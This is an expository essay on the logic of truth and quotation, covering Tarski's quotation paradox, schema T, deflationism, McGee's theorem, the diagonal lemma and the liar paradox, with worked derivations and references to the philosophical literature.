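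A quasi-quotation is therefore an abbreviated description of spelling, and we can bind its variables. For example, we can correctly write "for all sentences φ and ψ, [φ and ψ] is true if and only if φ is true and ψ is true". But quasi-quotation does not give us the one-line account of truth. In "for all φ, [φ] is true if and only if φ", the last φ stands in the place of a name, so an instance would read "'snow is white' is true if and only if 'snow is white'", which ends with a name where it needs a sentence. We need a variable that names a sentence in one place and stands in for the sentence itself in another.

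### Quotation as a function

In a passage quoted in *Could Tajtelbaum Question What Tarski Could Not?* (Wiślicki, 2020), Tarski treats 'p' as a function whose argument is a sentential variable and whose values are quotation names. He notes that this function would not be extensional, because two sentences with the same truth value can give different results. For example, "snow is white" and "2+2=4" are both true, but their names differ. Tarski concludes that nobody could give such functions a precise meaning.

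Wiślicki argues that, even for simple phrases, quotation cannot be a function of what the quoted phrase refers to. The first word of his paper is "could", so "the first word of this paper" and "the word 'could'" refer to the same thing. An ordinary function gives the same value for both, just as the mother of Cicero and the mother of Tully are the same woman. But the two phrases have different quotation names.

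He connects this with a puzzle that the Czech logician Karel Reach published in 1938. In "His name is Alfred", the speaker uses a name of the man's name rather than the name itself. Reach concluded that we cannot informatively state which name a thing has, because each attempt gives us only a name of the name. Suppose we call the word "Alfred" Zed. The man's name is then Zed, in the sense that Zed is the word he answers to, but a stranger who hears this still cannot call him by name. Quotation works better than "Zed" because we can read the word off from its quotation. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held a competition for solutions, and the winner made much the same point in 1957. He signed himself Al. Tajtelbaum, which was Tarski's original surname, and Wiślicki thinks he was Tarski. Tajtelbaum's solution was that, by a tacit convention, the same word denotes both a name and the name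 of that name.

Wiślicki infers that we lack a precise account of how a metalanguage arises from its object language. He worries that if we treat whatever stands between quotation marks as a bare string of letters, quotation will apply to strings and no longer to expressions of a language. This worry seems unnecessary for formal languages, since Tarski's letter-by-letter names already treat sentences as strings and his metalanguage supplies their translations separately. A function from strings to their names is also unproblematic as long as we give it a name of the string. To apply it to the phrase "the first word of this paper", we use a name that refers to the phrase itself, not to the word "could".

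A function on strings, however, does not meet the need that led Tarski to consider quotation functions. Its variable always takes the place of a name, but the one-line account of truth also uses p as a sentence. Suppose, then, that we let "for all p" bind p both inside and outside quotation marks.

### Tarski's paradox

Tarski let "c" abbreviate "the sentence printed on this page, line 6 from the top", and supposed that the sentence printed there was:

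for all p, if c is identical with the sentence 'p', then not p.

Write S for this sentence, so that 'S' is its quotation name. The argument has two premises:

(α) c = 'S'

(β) for all p and q, if 'p' = 'q', then p if and only if q.

We can check (α) by looking at the page. (β) says that identical sentences are equivalent, which Tarski thought nobody would doubt. He only sketched the rest, but it is short:

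1. Suppose S. Then for all p, if c = 'p', then not p.
2. Put S itself for p: if c = 'S', then not S.
3. By (α), c = 'S'. So not S.
4. Supposing S has led to not S. We may therefore conclude not S, without any supposition.
5. S is a generalisation, so if it fails there is a counterexample: for some p, c = 'p' and p. Call the counterexample q. Then c = 'q', and q.
6. By (α), c = 'S'. So 'q' = 'S'.
7. By (β), q if and only if S. Since q, it follows that S, which contradicts line 4.

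The word "true" occurs nowhere in S, in the premises or in the derivation. It does not need to, because a language with this kind of quotation can already define truth. Let "x is true" mean:

for some p, x = 'p' and p.

If snow is white, then 'snow is white' is true by this definition, since we can take "snow is white" as the p. Conversely, suppose 'snow is white' is true. Then for some p, 'snow is white' = 'p' and p. By (β), p is equivalent to "snow is white", so snow is white. The same reasoning works for every other sentence. S amounts to denying that for some p, c = 'p' and p, which by the definition is denying that c is true. Anyone who hoped to prevent paradoxes by banning the word "true" would also have to ban this combination of quotation and quantifiers.

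### Ways out

Tarski's solution was to treat each quotation as a single word and forbid quantifiers from binding variables inside it. In the sentence on line 6, 'p' then names the sixteenth letter of the alphabet. Since c is a sentence, not a letter, the condition "if c is identical with 'p'" is never met, so the generalisation is trivially true and harmless. Line 2 of the derivation no longer follows from line 1, because we may not substitute for the p inside the quotation marks. This rules out the one-line definition of truth but still allows all ordinary quotations and descriptions of spelling.

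Denying (β) is less attractive. (β) has ordinary exceptions, since "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. But S contains no "I", and its description of a line on a page refers to the same line throughout. Anyone who denies (β) must therefore explain how S changes its meaning in the middle of a seven-line argument. Without (β), the definition of truth would still let us infer from "snow is white" that 'snow is white' is true, but not the reverse.

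The remaining option is to restrict "for all p". In line 2 we substitute S for p, although S begins with "for all p". Suppose p may stand only for sentences that do not contain this quantifier. Then we cannot substitute S for p, and the contradiction no longer follows. S holds trivially, since no allowed sentence is identical with c. But the definition of truth as "for some p, x = 'p' and p" no longer covers sentences that contain the quantifier. To define truth for those sentences, we need a second quantifier with a wider range, and then a third for sentences that contain the second.

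Banning the binding of variables inside quotation marks is clearly the best of these options for anyone who only wants to name sentences, because ordinary quotation never allowed such binding. Tarski's paradox is therefore one of the errors that strict quotation prevents.

### Whether quotation names are enough for the paradox

András (2015), in *The inherent risks in using a name-forming function at object language level*, thinks the danger goes much further. He argues that a theory is inconsistent if its object language contains an unrestricted quotation function and a way to recover each formula from its name. He counts Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth, which has a single truth predicate, among such theories.

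His derivation uses a function γ from formulas to their names, and its inverse γ⁻¹, which leads from a name back to the formula. As in (β), he assumes that if x = y, then γ⁻¹(x) if and only if γ⁻¹(y). He then considers a name z for which

z = γ(for all y, if z = y, then not γ⁻¹(y)).

Applying γ⁻¹ to both sides shows that γ⁻¹(z) holds if and only if, for all y, if z = y, then not γ⁻¹(y). Since only z is identical with z, γ⁻¹(z) holds if and only if it does not. András draws the same conclusion when γ is quotation.

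This depends on the inverse function. In first-order logic, a function sign followed by a variable gives a name, as in "the mother of y", and we cannot write "not" in front of a name. But γ⁻¹(y) occurs after "not", so it has to be a formula. This formula must hold of the name of a sentence exactly when the sentence itself holds, as we expect of a truth predicate. András has therefore assumed an unrestricted truth predicate and written it as a function.

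Gupta and Belnap assume much less in the passage he cites against them. Their language "contains for each sentence A a quotational name 'A'", and the name refers to the sentence. The letter A is a variable of the metalanguage in which they describe the language. The language itself has only a very long list of names. It has no quotation function that takes a variable, and no means of getting from a name to a use of the sentence it names. Adding such a list to a consistent theory cannot create a contradiction. We can take any consistent theory without names for sentences, add the sentences to its domain, and let each new name refer to its sentence. Every sentence that was true before can remain true if we restrict the old quantifiers to the old objects.

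András advises logicians to keep name-forming functions in the metalanguage or to restrict them so that they cannot form names of names. In *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, Halbach and Rossi (2024) describe a language that does neither. It has exactly one constant for each string of its symbols, including strings that contain such constants, so it has names of names, names of those names, and so on. It also has a function sign q for the function that takes an expression to its quotation constant, and the variable x in q(x) can be bound. The basic axioms for q are true of strings of symbols, so they are consistent. We can use them to construct self-referential sentences, but deriving a contradiction requires further principles about a predicate such as truth.

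András is right that no consistent language can contain the kind of inverse function he describes. But a theory can give every sentence a quotation name without one, so his argument does not refute the revision theory.

### Prior's paradox

If forbidding variables inside quotation marks prevents Tarski's paradox, one might avoid quotation altogether and quantify over what people say or believe. The variable p then takes the place of a whole sentence and never appears inside a name. Some logicians prefer such variables to a truth predicate, but Arthur Prior showed in 1961 that they also have a strange consequence.

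Suppose that at noon Mary says that nothing she says at noon is so. More exactly, she says that for all p, if she says at noon that p, then not p. Call what she says R. If R, then not R, because she says R at noon. So not R, and Mary says something false at noon. But since R is false, it has a counterexample, something she says at noon that is so. Mary therefore says at least two things at noon, one true and one false. This is odd, because it seems possible for her to utter a single sentence at noon and say only one thing by it.

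Williamson's *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano* states Prior's result for any sentence operator Q in place of "Mary says at noon that". If Q applies to the claim that, for all p, if Qp then not p, then Q applies to something true and to something false. Tarski's paradox is a special case if we allow binding into quotation. Let Qp be "c = 'p'". Prior's result then implies that c is identical with two sentences, one true and one false. This contradicts (β), whereas the result in Mary's case was only odd.

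Strict quotation does not help with Mary, because the argument contains no quotation marks. One can again restrict "for all p", so that "for all p, if Mary says at noon that p, then not p" does not imply the case where p is R. In *Higher-order free logic and the Prior-Kaplan paradox*, Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016) compare a restriction of this kind with the more familiar method of dividing the quantifier into levels, and are largely pessimistic about both. Tucker, in *Propositions and Paradoxes*, also considers truth-value gaps and a restriction on which attitudes people can have. Under that last restriction, Mary would utter the words at noon but fail to say what they seem to express.

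## The disquotational schema and what it leaves out

The sentence "for all p, 'p' is true if and only if p" would tell us in one line when any sentence is true. But it needs a quantifier that binds variables inside quotation marks, and with unrestricted quantifiers of that kind Tarski derived a contradiction. We can still give the condition for one sentence at a time:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

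On the left, a speaker mentions the sentence and says that it is true. On the right, the speaker uses it to talk about snow. The line looks emptier than it is, because the same three words appear twice. With the code number from earlier, the corresponding line about arithmetic is

Tr(1220122114) if and only if 2+2=4.

The left side is now visibly about a string of signs and the right side about numbers. Both lines are instances of the disquotational schema, or schema T:

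Tr(⌜A⌝) if and only if A.

It is often useful to treat the schema's two halves as separate rules. Capture lets us infer Tr(⌜A⌝) from A, and release lets us infer A from Tr(⌜A⌝).

### A test for definitions of truth

Schema T is not a sentence, because A is a placeholder. Replacing both As with the same sentence gives an instance of the schema, which is true or false. We cannot turn the schema into a single sentence by writing "for all x" in front of it. As Lavinia Picollo and Thomas Schindler point out in *Is Deflationism Compatible With Compositional and Tarskian Truth Theories?*, each instance both mentions and uses the sentence it is about, and an ordinary variable cannot do both.

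Tarski reports that one critic took the schema for a definition, found it too brief, and considered expanding it to "X is true if and only if p is true". But if we replace p with the sentence "snow is white", the right side becomes "snow is white is true", which is ungrammatical. If we replace p with the sentence's name, the two sides are the same and the expanded schema is useless.

Tarski regarded each instance as a partial definition, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. If a language had only two sentences, we could combine the partial definitions into a complete one:

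x is true if and only if (x = "snow is white" and snow is white) or (x = "grass is green" and grass is green).

A list like this works for any finite number of sentences. But a language with the word "and" has infinitely many, so the list would never end. Tarski therefore used the instances as a test. A definition of truth is materially adequate if every instance of schema T follows from it. (His own definition passes the test by working through the structure of sentences.)

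The test determines which sentences count as true. If two predicates, Tr₁ and Tr₂, both pass, then for every sentence A, Tr₁(⌜A⌝) if and only if A, and A if and only if Tr₂(⌜A⌝), so the two predicates apply to the same sentences. Tarski concluded that all materially adequate definitions for a language are equivalent.

The words "for a language" are necessary. The string "10+10=100" is true in binary notation, where it means that two and two make four, and false in decimal notation. If we ignored the difference, we would have two instances for the same string:

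"10+10=100" is true if and only if two and two make four.

"10+10=100" is true if and only if ten and ten make a hundred.

Together they imply that two and two make four if and only if ten and ten make a hundred, which is false. Writing "true in binary" in the first line and "true in decimal" in the second fixes this. The first line also shows that the right side can translate the quoted sentence instead of repeating it.

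### Instances that fail without a paradox

In *The Liar and the New T-Schema*, Stephen Read (2010) retells a story in which Carnap asked Tarski in the early 1930s how one could define truth for an empirical sentence like "This table is black". Tarski replied that "This table is black" is true if and only if this table is black. Carnap later said that the scales had fallen from his eyes.

The example has a hidden problem, because "this table" can refer to different tables. Read takes a similar case from Davidson. "'That book was stolen' is true if and only if that book was stolen" is reliable only if both occurrences of "that book" refer to the same book. Likewise, "'I am tired' is true if and only if I am tired" can fail if you say the quoted sentence and I am wide awake. We can repair this by mentioning the speaker and the time: "I am tired", as said by Mary at noon, is true if and only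 if Mary is tired at noon. But this does more than remove quotation marks, since the right side has "Mary" where the quotation has "I".

The logician Jaakko Hintikka found a failure that does not involve such words. His example, in Read's version, is "'Any man is mortal' is true if and only if any man is mortal." The trouble is that "any" changes its contribution after "if". "Any man can run a mile in four minutes" is a claim about all men, but "if any man can run a mile in four minutes" means "if at least one man can". So the instance

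"Any man can run a mile in four minutes" is true if any man can run a mile in four minutes

lets a single athlete make a claim about all men true. The words inside and outside the quotation marks are the same, but they do not make the same contribution.

These failures make English harder to describe, but they are not a deep problem for schema T. Formal languages contain no "I" or "that book", and they replace "any" with a quantifier whose scope is marked by brackets. Picollo and Schindler point out that first-order logic already requires us to rewrite English arguments in this way before checking them.

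### Whether there is more to truth than the schema

Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences presents instances of Tarski's schema as a way to practise telling encoded sentences from states of the outside world. He writes that "[s]aying 'true' compares a belief to reality", whereas reality doesn't need to be compared with a belief to be real.

The instances fit this description, but they do not establish it. Neither side of "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" mentions a comparison. "If and only if" also holds in both directions, while the dependence Yudkowsky has in mind runs only one way. The sentence is true because snow is white, not the other way round. Read sums up the schema as the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says they are. He notes that the philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a platitude, and that Julian Dodd thinks nobody in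 the debate would deny it, not even those who hold that truth is coherence among beliefs. If so, the schema cannot settle the debate.

Tarski was cautious. He wanted to do justice to Aristotle's remark that it is true to say of what is that it is, but he found phrases like "agreement with reality" too imprecise for a definition. He also said he would not feel hurt if a world congress of truth theorists voted to reserve "true" for another notion and to call his "frue".

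Deflationists draw a bolder conclusion from the same platitude. Paul Horwich, one of the best-known, holds that the schema captures the concept of truth entirely, although his version is about propositions: the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, truth has no hidden nature for philosophers to discover, just as "and" has none. A deflationist can also account for the "because" in the claim that the sentence is true because snow is white. Physics explains why snow is white, and the schema lets us infer from this that the sentence is true, but the truth of the sentence doesn't explain why snow is white.

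Heck (2005), in *Truth and disquotation*, argues that the ordinary word "true" is not a disquotational predicate and that we don't need one. Read thinks that schema T holds only by luck, because a sentence says more than it spells out. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, also says that 4 is. He proposes that a sentence is true if and only if everything it says is so, where what it says includes whatever it implies. This principle and schema T give different results only for sentences like the liar, because if an ordinary sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture holds, so does everything it implies.

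### Why deflationists keep the word

Earlier philosophers such as Frank Ramsey and A. J. Ayer came close to saying that we might as well drop the word "true" if "'Snow is white' is true" merely gives us back "snow is white". Modern deflationists think the word is indispensable. Their reason comes from a few pages of Quine's *Philosophy of Logic*, which David (2008), in *Quine's Ladder*, calls the central document for deflationary views.

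Picollo and Schindler (2018), in *Deflationism and the Function of Truth*, reconstruct the reasoning. From "Tom is mortal", "Dick is mortal" and so on, we can generalise to "All men are mortal", because the sentences differ only in a name. We cannot do the same with these:

Tom is mortal or Tom is not mortal.

Grass is green or grass is not green.

What changes from one to the next is a whole sentence, and English has no pronoun for that position. But by schema T we can replace "Tom is mortal" with "'Tom is mortal' is true":

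"Tom is mortal" is true or "Tom is mortal" is not true.

Now the part that varies is the quotation name of a sentence, so we can replace it with a variable and generalise to say that every sentence is true or not true.

Someone who accepts a scientific theory is in the same position. The theory has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can assert them one by one, but anyone can say "Everything that follows from this theory is true." If 2+2=4 follows from the theory, we infer Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝) and, by release, 2+2=4, so the speaker has mentioned sentences only to say something about numbers.

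Halbach made this more precise for sentences that do not contain Tr. He proved that, given the instances of schema T, the single sentence "All theorems of arithmetic are true" has exactly the same consequences among these sentences as the infinite set of conditionals of the form "if ⌜A⌝ is a theorem of arithmetic, then A".

In *Disquotation and Infinite Conjunctions*, Picollo and Schindler (2017) noticed that the proof needs only release. This matters because many philosophers think a truth predicate cannot express such generalisations unless it obeys both rules without exception. Hartry Field, another leading deflationist, gives an example that seems to need capture as well. Suppose I say, "If everything Jones said is true, the plan will fail," and it turns out that Jones said only A. To conclude that the plan will fail if A, I have to get from A to Tr(⌜A⌝). Picollo and Schindler suggest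 that I could instead have said that a different sentence is true, the one made up of "if", whatever Jones said, and "then the plan will fail". Release then gives me "if A, then the plan will fail".

This works, but it is an unnatural way to talk, and it is sometimes too weak. From "Every truth is knowable" and "All theorems of arithmetic are true" we can infer that all theorems of arithmetic are knowable. The rewritten version, "Every sentence of the form 'if A, then ⌜A⌝ is knowable' is true", lets us infer this only for one theorem at a time. Picollo and Schindler admit that release alone is not a satisfactory theory of truth.

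### What the instances cannot prove

If truth is a device for generalising, a theory of truth should prove some general facts about truth. A modest example is that a conjunction is true if and only if both conjuncts are.

For any two given sentences A and B, we can prove that Tr(⌜A and B⌝) if and only if Tr(⌜A⌝) and Tr(⌜B⌝). By schema T, Tr(⌜A and B⌝) if and only if A and B. By two more instances, A and B both hold if and only if Tr(⌜A⌝) and Tr(⌜B⌝). We can repeat this proof for any pair of sentences, but we cannot prove the generalisation about all pairs, even if we accept every instance of schema T for sentences without Tr.

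This is because a proof has finitely many lines and so uses finitely many instances. Suppose somebody claims to have proved the generalisation from arithmetic and the instances for a thousand sentences. We can list those sentences, adding "2+2=4" if none of them is true, and read "true" as "on the list and true", as in the definition for the language with two sentences. All the premises are correct on this reading. Let A be the longest true sentence on the list. "A and A" is also true but longer, so it is not on the list and does not count as true, although both its conjuncts do. The generalisation is therefore false on a reading that makes all the premises correct, so the supposed proof must contain a mistake.

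The obvious remedy is to add the missing generalisations as axioms. For the language of arithmetic, the compositional axioms are of this kind:

- An equation is true if and only if the terms on its two sides have the same value.
- The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both conjuncts are true.
- A sentence "for all x, F(x)" is true if and only if every result of putting a numeral for x in F(x) is true.

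There are similar axioms for the other logical words. They apply only to sentences without Tr, and together with arithmetic they form the theory CT. Instead of assuming the instances of schema T, we can now derive them by using the axioms to remove the quotation marks step by step. For example, "2+2=4 and not 2+2=5" is true if and only if "2+2=4" is true and "not 2+2=5" is true. By the axiom for negation, that is so if and only if "2+2=4" is true and "2+2=5" is not. By the axiom for equations, that is so if and only if 2+2=4 and not 2+2=5.

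CT also proves new facts about arithmetic itself. Let the underlying theory be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. In CT we can prove that all the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. Since "0=1" is not true, it is not a theorem, and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The proof in CT applies mathematical induction to formulas that contain Tr, and without this use of induction CT would prove no new facts about arithmetic.

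The instances of schema T for sentences without Tr prove no new arithmetical sentences, even with induction for formulas containing Tr. Any proof uses only finitely many of these instances, so we can replace Tr with a definition by a finite list and obtain a proof without a truth predicate.

### Whether deflationists can accept compositional axioms

This gives critics of deflationism two arguments. First, if the schema is all there is to truth, it should explain why every conjunction with true conjuncts is true, but that generalisation does not follow from the schema's instances. Second, the logician Stewart Shapiro has argued that if truth is as insubstantial as deflationists think, we should learn nothing new about numbers by adding it to arithmetic.

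Horwich replies to the first argument that the instances need not do all the explaining by themselves, as long as whatever else we use is not specifically about truth. Picollo and Schindler suggest a suitable addition:

If the theory proves F(t) for every name t, then F holds of everything that has a name.

Let the theory consist of arithmetic and the instances. It proves each particular case of the claim about conjunctions, and we can show this inside arithmetic because all the proofs follow the same pattern. Every sentence has a name, so the principle takes us from the cases to the generalisation. The theory cannot prove the principle, but Picollo and Schindler argue that anyone who firmly accepts the theory must accept it too. Someone who rejected the principle would be saying that the theory proves F(t) for every name t but that one of these theorems is false.

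This principle may seem to be about truth, since it amounts to trusting what the theory proves. Picollo and Schindler reply that it does not contain the word "true". Their reply is fair, and it shows that a deflationist can accept compositional axioms. But deriving those axioms requires trusting everything one can prove from the instances, which is more than accepting each instance. The claim that the instances are a complete account of truth is therefore too strong.

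Their reply to Shapiro seems better. They compare the truth predicate to the quantifiers of second-order logic, which bind variables in the place of predicates, as in "there is something that Tom and Dick both are". Adding these quantifiers to Peano arithmetic and restating induction with them also lets us prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Yet the quantifiers don't describe a property of anything; they let us say more and so apply induction to more statements. If "true" does the same job, we should expect it to lead to new theorems.

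### McGee's theorem

The instances so far concern sentences without Tr. A deflationist will want more, since people also generalise over statements that contain the word "true". But we cannot keep all the instances, because the one for the liar sentence is contradictory in classical logic. *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naïve Comprehension* (Incurvati and Murzi, 2014) quotes Horwich's original proposal for choosing which to exclude. The theory must avoid liar-type contradictions, the set of excluded instances must be as small as possible, and there should be a simple constructive way to specify that set.

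Vann McGee proved in 1992 that this advice does not pick out a single theory. Let P be any sentence at all, for example "The number of stars is even." The diagonal lemma, a standard tool for constructing self-referential sentences, provides a sentence B that is equivalent to

⌜B⌝ is true if and only if the number of stars is even.

Suppose we accept the instance of schema T for B, so that B and Tr(⌜B⌝) either both hold or both fail.

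1. If both hold, then since B holds, Tr(⌜B⌝) if and only if P. Since Tr(⌜B⌝) holds, so does P.
2. If both fail, then since B fails, Tr(⌜B⌝) and P do not agree. Since Tr(⌜B⌝) fails, P holds.

Either way, the number of stars is even, so an instance of schema T implies a claim about astronomy. Conversely, if P holds, then B is equivalent to Tr(⌜B⌝), so the instance holds too. The instance is therefore equivalent to P, and it is consistent with the rest of what we accept exactly when P is.

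The same construction with "The number of stars is odd" gives a sentence C, and the instance for C implies that the number is odd. If nothing else we accept settles whether the number is even or odd, each instance is consistent by itself, but the two are inconsistent together. If we start with the instance for B and keep adding instances as long as the result is consistent, we get a maximal set that implies an even number of stars. Starting with the instance for C instead gives a maximal set that implies an odd number. The rule gives us no reason to prefer one set to the other.

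We can do this for every sentence of the language, so each maximal set proves either P or its negation, whatever P is. But by a theorem of Gödel's that J. Barkley Rosser strengthened, no consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can prove or refute every sentence of its language if a computer program can list its axioms. So nobody can write down a maximal set, even as a rule for generating it, and Horwich's demand for a constructive specification cannot be met either. In *Maximal consistent sets of instances of Tarski's schema (T)*, McGee called the requirement of maximal consistency "both too weak and too strong". It is too strong because we cannot construct a theory that meets it, and too weak because a theory that did meet it might have none of the features that make truth useful.

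The example of the stars shows that the instances of the schema we keep can be more dangerous than the ones we exclude. Horwich remarked that excluding some instances need not matter much, since most of science does not use the concept of truth, and he may be right about that.

Christensen (2016), in *McGee on Horwich*, defends Horwich by arguing that his theory is about propositions and so cannot be assessed by the methods used for sentences. This would be a good defence if sentences like B expressed no proposition. If B does express one, the reasoning about the stars seems to apply to that proposition too, so the defence needs an account of which sentences express propositions.

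Picollo and Schindler draw a further consequence from McGee's construction. Since every sentence is equivalent to some instance of schema T, every theory of truth is equivalent to one that consists only of such instances. That includes theories no deflationist would accept, such as one on which truth is essentially correspondence with the facts, provided the language can express this. Deflationists therefore have to say which instances they accept, and their reason for the choice cannot be consistency alone.

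They themselves suggest treating the truth predicate as a tool. Someone who wants to discover the nature of truth has to explain why schema T fails for the liar, but someone who only wants a way to generalise can give up some instances and accept that the tool has limits. One option is to keep only the instances for sentences without Tr. This restricted schema is consistent, and it lets us say that all theorems of arithmetic are true. But it does not let us say in one sentence that everything that follows from our own theory is true, because some of those consequences contain Tr.

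## How a sentence comes to speak of itself, and the liar paradox

Schema T fails for the liar sentence, which denies its own truth. It is not obvious that a language can contain such a sentence. The phrase "this sentence" is suspect, and careful quotation might show that it refers to nothing. Logicians have therefore looked for other ways to make a sentence refer to itself.

### By place, by quotation and by number

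Tarski used a place. Line 31 on page 347 of his 1944 paper reads "The sentence printed in this paper on p. 347, l. 31, is not true." Let "s" abbreviate that sentence. Then:

1. 's' is true if and only if the sentence on p. 347, l. 31, is not true. (schema T)
2. 's' = the sentence on p. 347, l. 31. (by looking at the page)
3. 's' is true if and only if 's' is not true. (substitution of identicals)

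Line 3 is a contradiction, but line 2 is an empirical fact that the printer could have changed by starting the page one line lower.

Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, found a method that needs no page. He considers the objection that in "This sentence is false" the subject refers to nothing, because we cannot put a quotation in its place. If we try, we get "'This sentence is false' is false", which is about a shorter sentence and creates no paradox. Quine's reply uses the nine-word phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation". Write the phrase twice, with quotation marks around the first copy. With "untruth" for "falsehood", to match the liar used here, the result is:

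"Yields an untruth when appended to its own quotation" yields an untruth when appended to its own quotation.

A speaker of this sentence mentions the first copy of the phrase and uses the second to describe the result of writing the phrase after its own quotation. That result is the displayed sentence itself. So the sentence is true if and only if it is untrue, although it contains neither "this sentence" nor a page number.

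Tarski gave a similar construction in a footnote. It starts with a sentence that begins with "Every sentence" and replaces those two words with "The sentence" followed by a quotation of the whole original. The original counts as applicable if the new sentence is true. From "Every sentence is non-applicable" we get "The sentence 'Every sentence is non-applicable' is non-applicable", so the original is applicable if and only if it is non-applicable.

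Quine's phrase works because English lets us form a sentence by writing a verb phrase after a noun phrase. Formal languages have no such rule, so MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Self-reference* uses substitution for a variable instead. For example, if we replace the x in "x contains fewer than ten words" with the quotation of that whole expression, we get the true sentence "'x contains fewer than ten words' contains fewer than ten words". In arithmetic, we substitute a code number instead of a quotation.

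Let the variable x have the code 25 in the coding used earlier. The formula "x=4" then has the number 252114. Replacing x with this number gives the false sentence "252114=4", whose number is 1215121111142114. We write d(252114) = 1215121111142114, where d stands for "the diagonalisation of". In general, if n is the number of a formula with the variable x, then d(n) is the number of the sentence formed by replacing x with the numeral for n.

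### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence G for which the theory proves

G if and only if F(⌜G⌝).

Anyone can calculate d with pencil and paper, and even weak theories of arithmetic can prove the correct values of functions that we can calculate by a fixed procedure. Suppose for simplicity that the language has the sign d for this function. The proof then follows Quine's sentence step by step:

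1. Choose a property F(x). In Quine's sentence it is being an untruth.
2. Form the formula F(d(x)), which applies F to the diagonalisation of x. This corresponds to the nine-word phrase, which applies "untruth" to the result of appending something to its own quotation.
3. Let e be the numeral for the code number of F(d(x)). It corresponds to the quotation of the phrase.
4. Put e in place of x. The result is F(d(e)), which we call G. This corresponds to writing the phrase after its own quotation.
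5. Calculate d(e). By the definition of d, we take the formula with the number e, which is F(d(x)), and put e in place of x. That gives F(d(e)), which is G. So the theory proves d(e) = ⌜G⌝. Quine's sentence likewise describes a result that turns out to be the sentence itself.
6. Since d(e) = ⌜G⌝, F(d(e)) holds if and only if F(⌜G⌝) does. But F(d(e)) is G, so G if and only if F(⌜G⌝).

Step 6 substitutes equals for equals, which failed in belief reports. It is correct here because the term d(e) is used, rather than appearing inside a quoted sentence.

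The lemma also applies to harmless properties. Let F(x) be Even(x), "x is an even number". Then G is the sentence Even(d(e)), which holds if and only if its own code number is even. But the sentence ends with a closing bracket, whose code is 23, so its code number ends in 23 and is odd, which makes G false.

Gödel used this method in 1931. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2023) credits Carnap with first isolating the lemma, in 1934.

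### Equivalence and self-reference

The lemma guarantees only a sentence equivalent to a statement about that sentence. Heck points out in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* that G and F(⌜G⌝) are different sentences. F(⌜G⌝) refers to G, not to itself. G does refer to itself, but only through a description that happens to fit it, like Tarski's "the sentence printed in this paper on p. 347, l. 31". In a language with the sign d, the description is the term d(e). The usual language of arithmetic has no such sign, so there G has to take the form "for some y, y is the diagonalisation of e, and F(y)".

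The difference is usually unimportant, because we can replace G with F(⌜G⌝) whenever we like. Heck gives an exception:

The right-hand side of this sentence is true if and only if the left-hand side of this sentence is false.

The left side is the claim that the right side is true, and the right side is the claim that the left side is false, so neither side can consistently be true or false. If we apply the lemma in the usual language of arithmetic, the resulting G begins with "for some y" and has no left or right side. The claims that its right side is true and that its left side is false are therefore both false. Since they agree in truth value, G is provable in arithmetic, although it should be paradoxical. If we add signs like d to the language, G keeps the form of the original sentence and the paradox returns.

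Equivalence is also too weak a test of self-reference. "2+2=4" is equivalent to "2+2=4 and 1220122114=1220122114", which mentions "2+2=4" by its number, but nobody would call "2+2=4" self-referential. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* notes that every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent in this sense to some statement about itself.

Logicians nevertheless often say that a sentence "says of itself" that it is F when the theory proves that the sentence holds if and only if it is F. Lajevardi and Salehi warn against concluding that such a sentence is true whenever it is F. Suppose a theory has a false theorem K. It also proves ⌜K⌝ = ⌜K⌝, so it proves that K holds if and only if ⌜K⌝ = ⌜K⌝. By this test, K says of itself that it is identical with K, which it is, but K is false. To infer that the sentence is true because it is F, we need a further premise, for example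 that all the theory's theorems are true.

### The liar, line by line

If we apply the lemma to the formula "not Tr(x)", we get a sentence L for which

L if and only if not Tr(⌜L⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction as follows:

1. Tr(⌜L⌝) or not Tr(⌜L⌝). (excluded middle)
2. Suppose Tr(⌜L⌝).
3. L. (release, from 2)
4. Not Tr(⌜L⌝). (diagonal lemma, from 3)
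5. Tr(⌜L⌝) and not Tr(⌜L⌝). (conjunction, from 2 and 4)
6. Suppose instead that not Tr(⌜L⌝).
7. L. (diagonal lemma, from 6)
8. Tr(⌜L⌝). (capture, from 7)
9. Tr(⌜L⌝) and not Tr(⌜L⌝). (conjunction, from 6 and 8)
10. Tr(⌜L⌝) and not Tr(⌜L⌝), without any supposition. (proof by cases, from 1, 2–5 and 6–9)
11. Any sentence you like. (explosion, from 10)

Explosion is the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* uses it to prove that 1+1=3. Given both L and not L, we infer "L or 1+1=3" from L, and then 1+1=3 from not L. Tarski doubted that this is why people reject inconsistent theories, because people who know no modern logic reject them too. He thought people reject them because an inconsistent theory must contain a false sentence.

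The derivation does not depend on excluded middle. Lines 2 to 4 show that supposing Tr(⌜L⌝) leads to its denial, so we may conclude "not Tr(⌜L⌝)" outright, and lines 7 and 8 then give Tr(⌜L⌝). Saying that L is neither true nor false does not help either, though that reply may seem to work for "This sentence is false". Whatever is neither true nor false is not true, so L would hold after all.

### Arithmetic cannot define its own truth

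So far Tr has been a new predicate that we added to arithmetic. Using only the signs it already has, arithmetic can define many properties of sentences through their code numbers, such as having a proof from given axioms, but Tarski proved that it cannot define truth this way.

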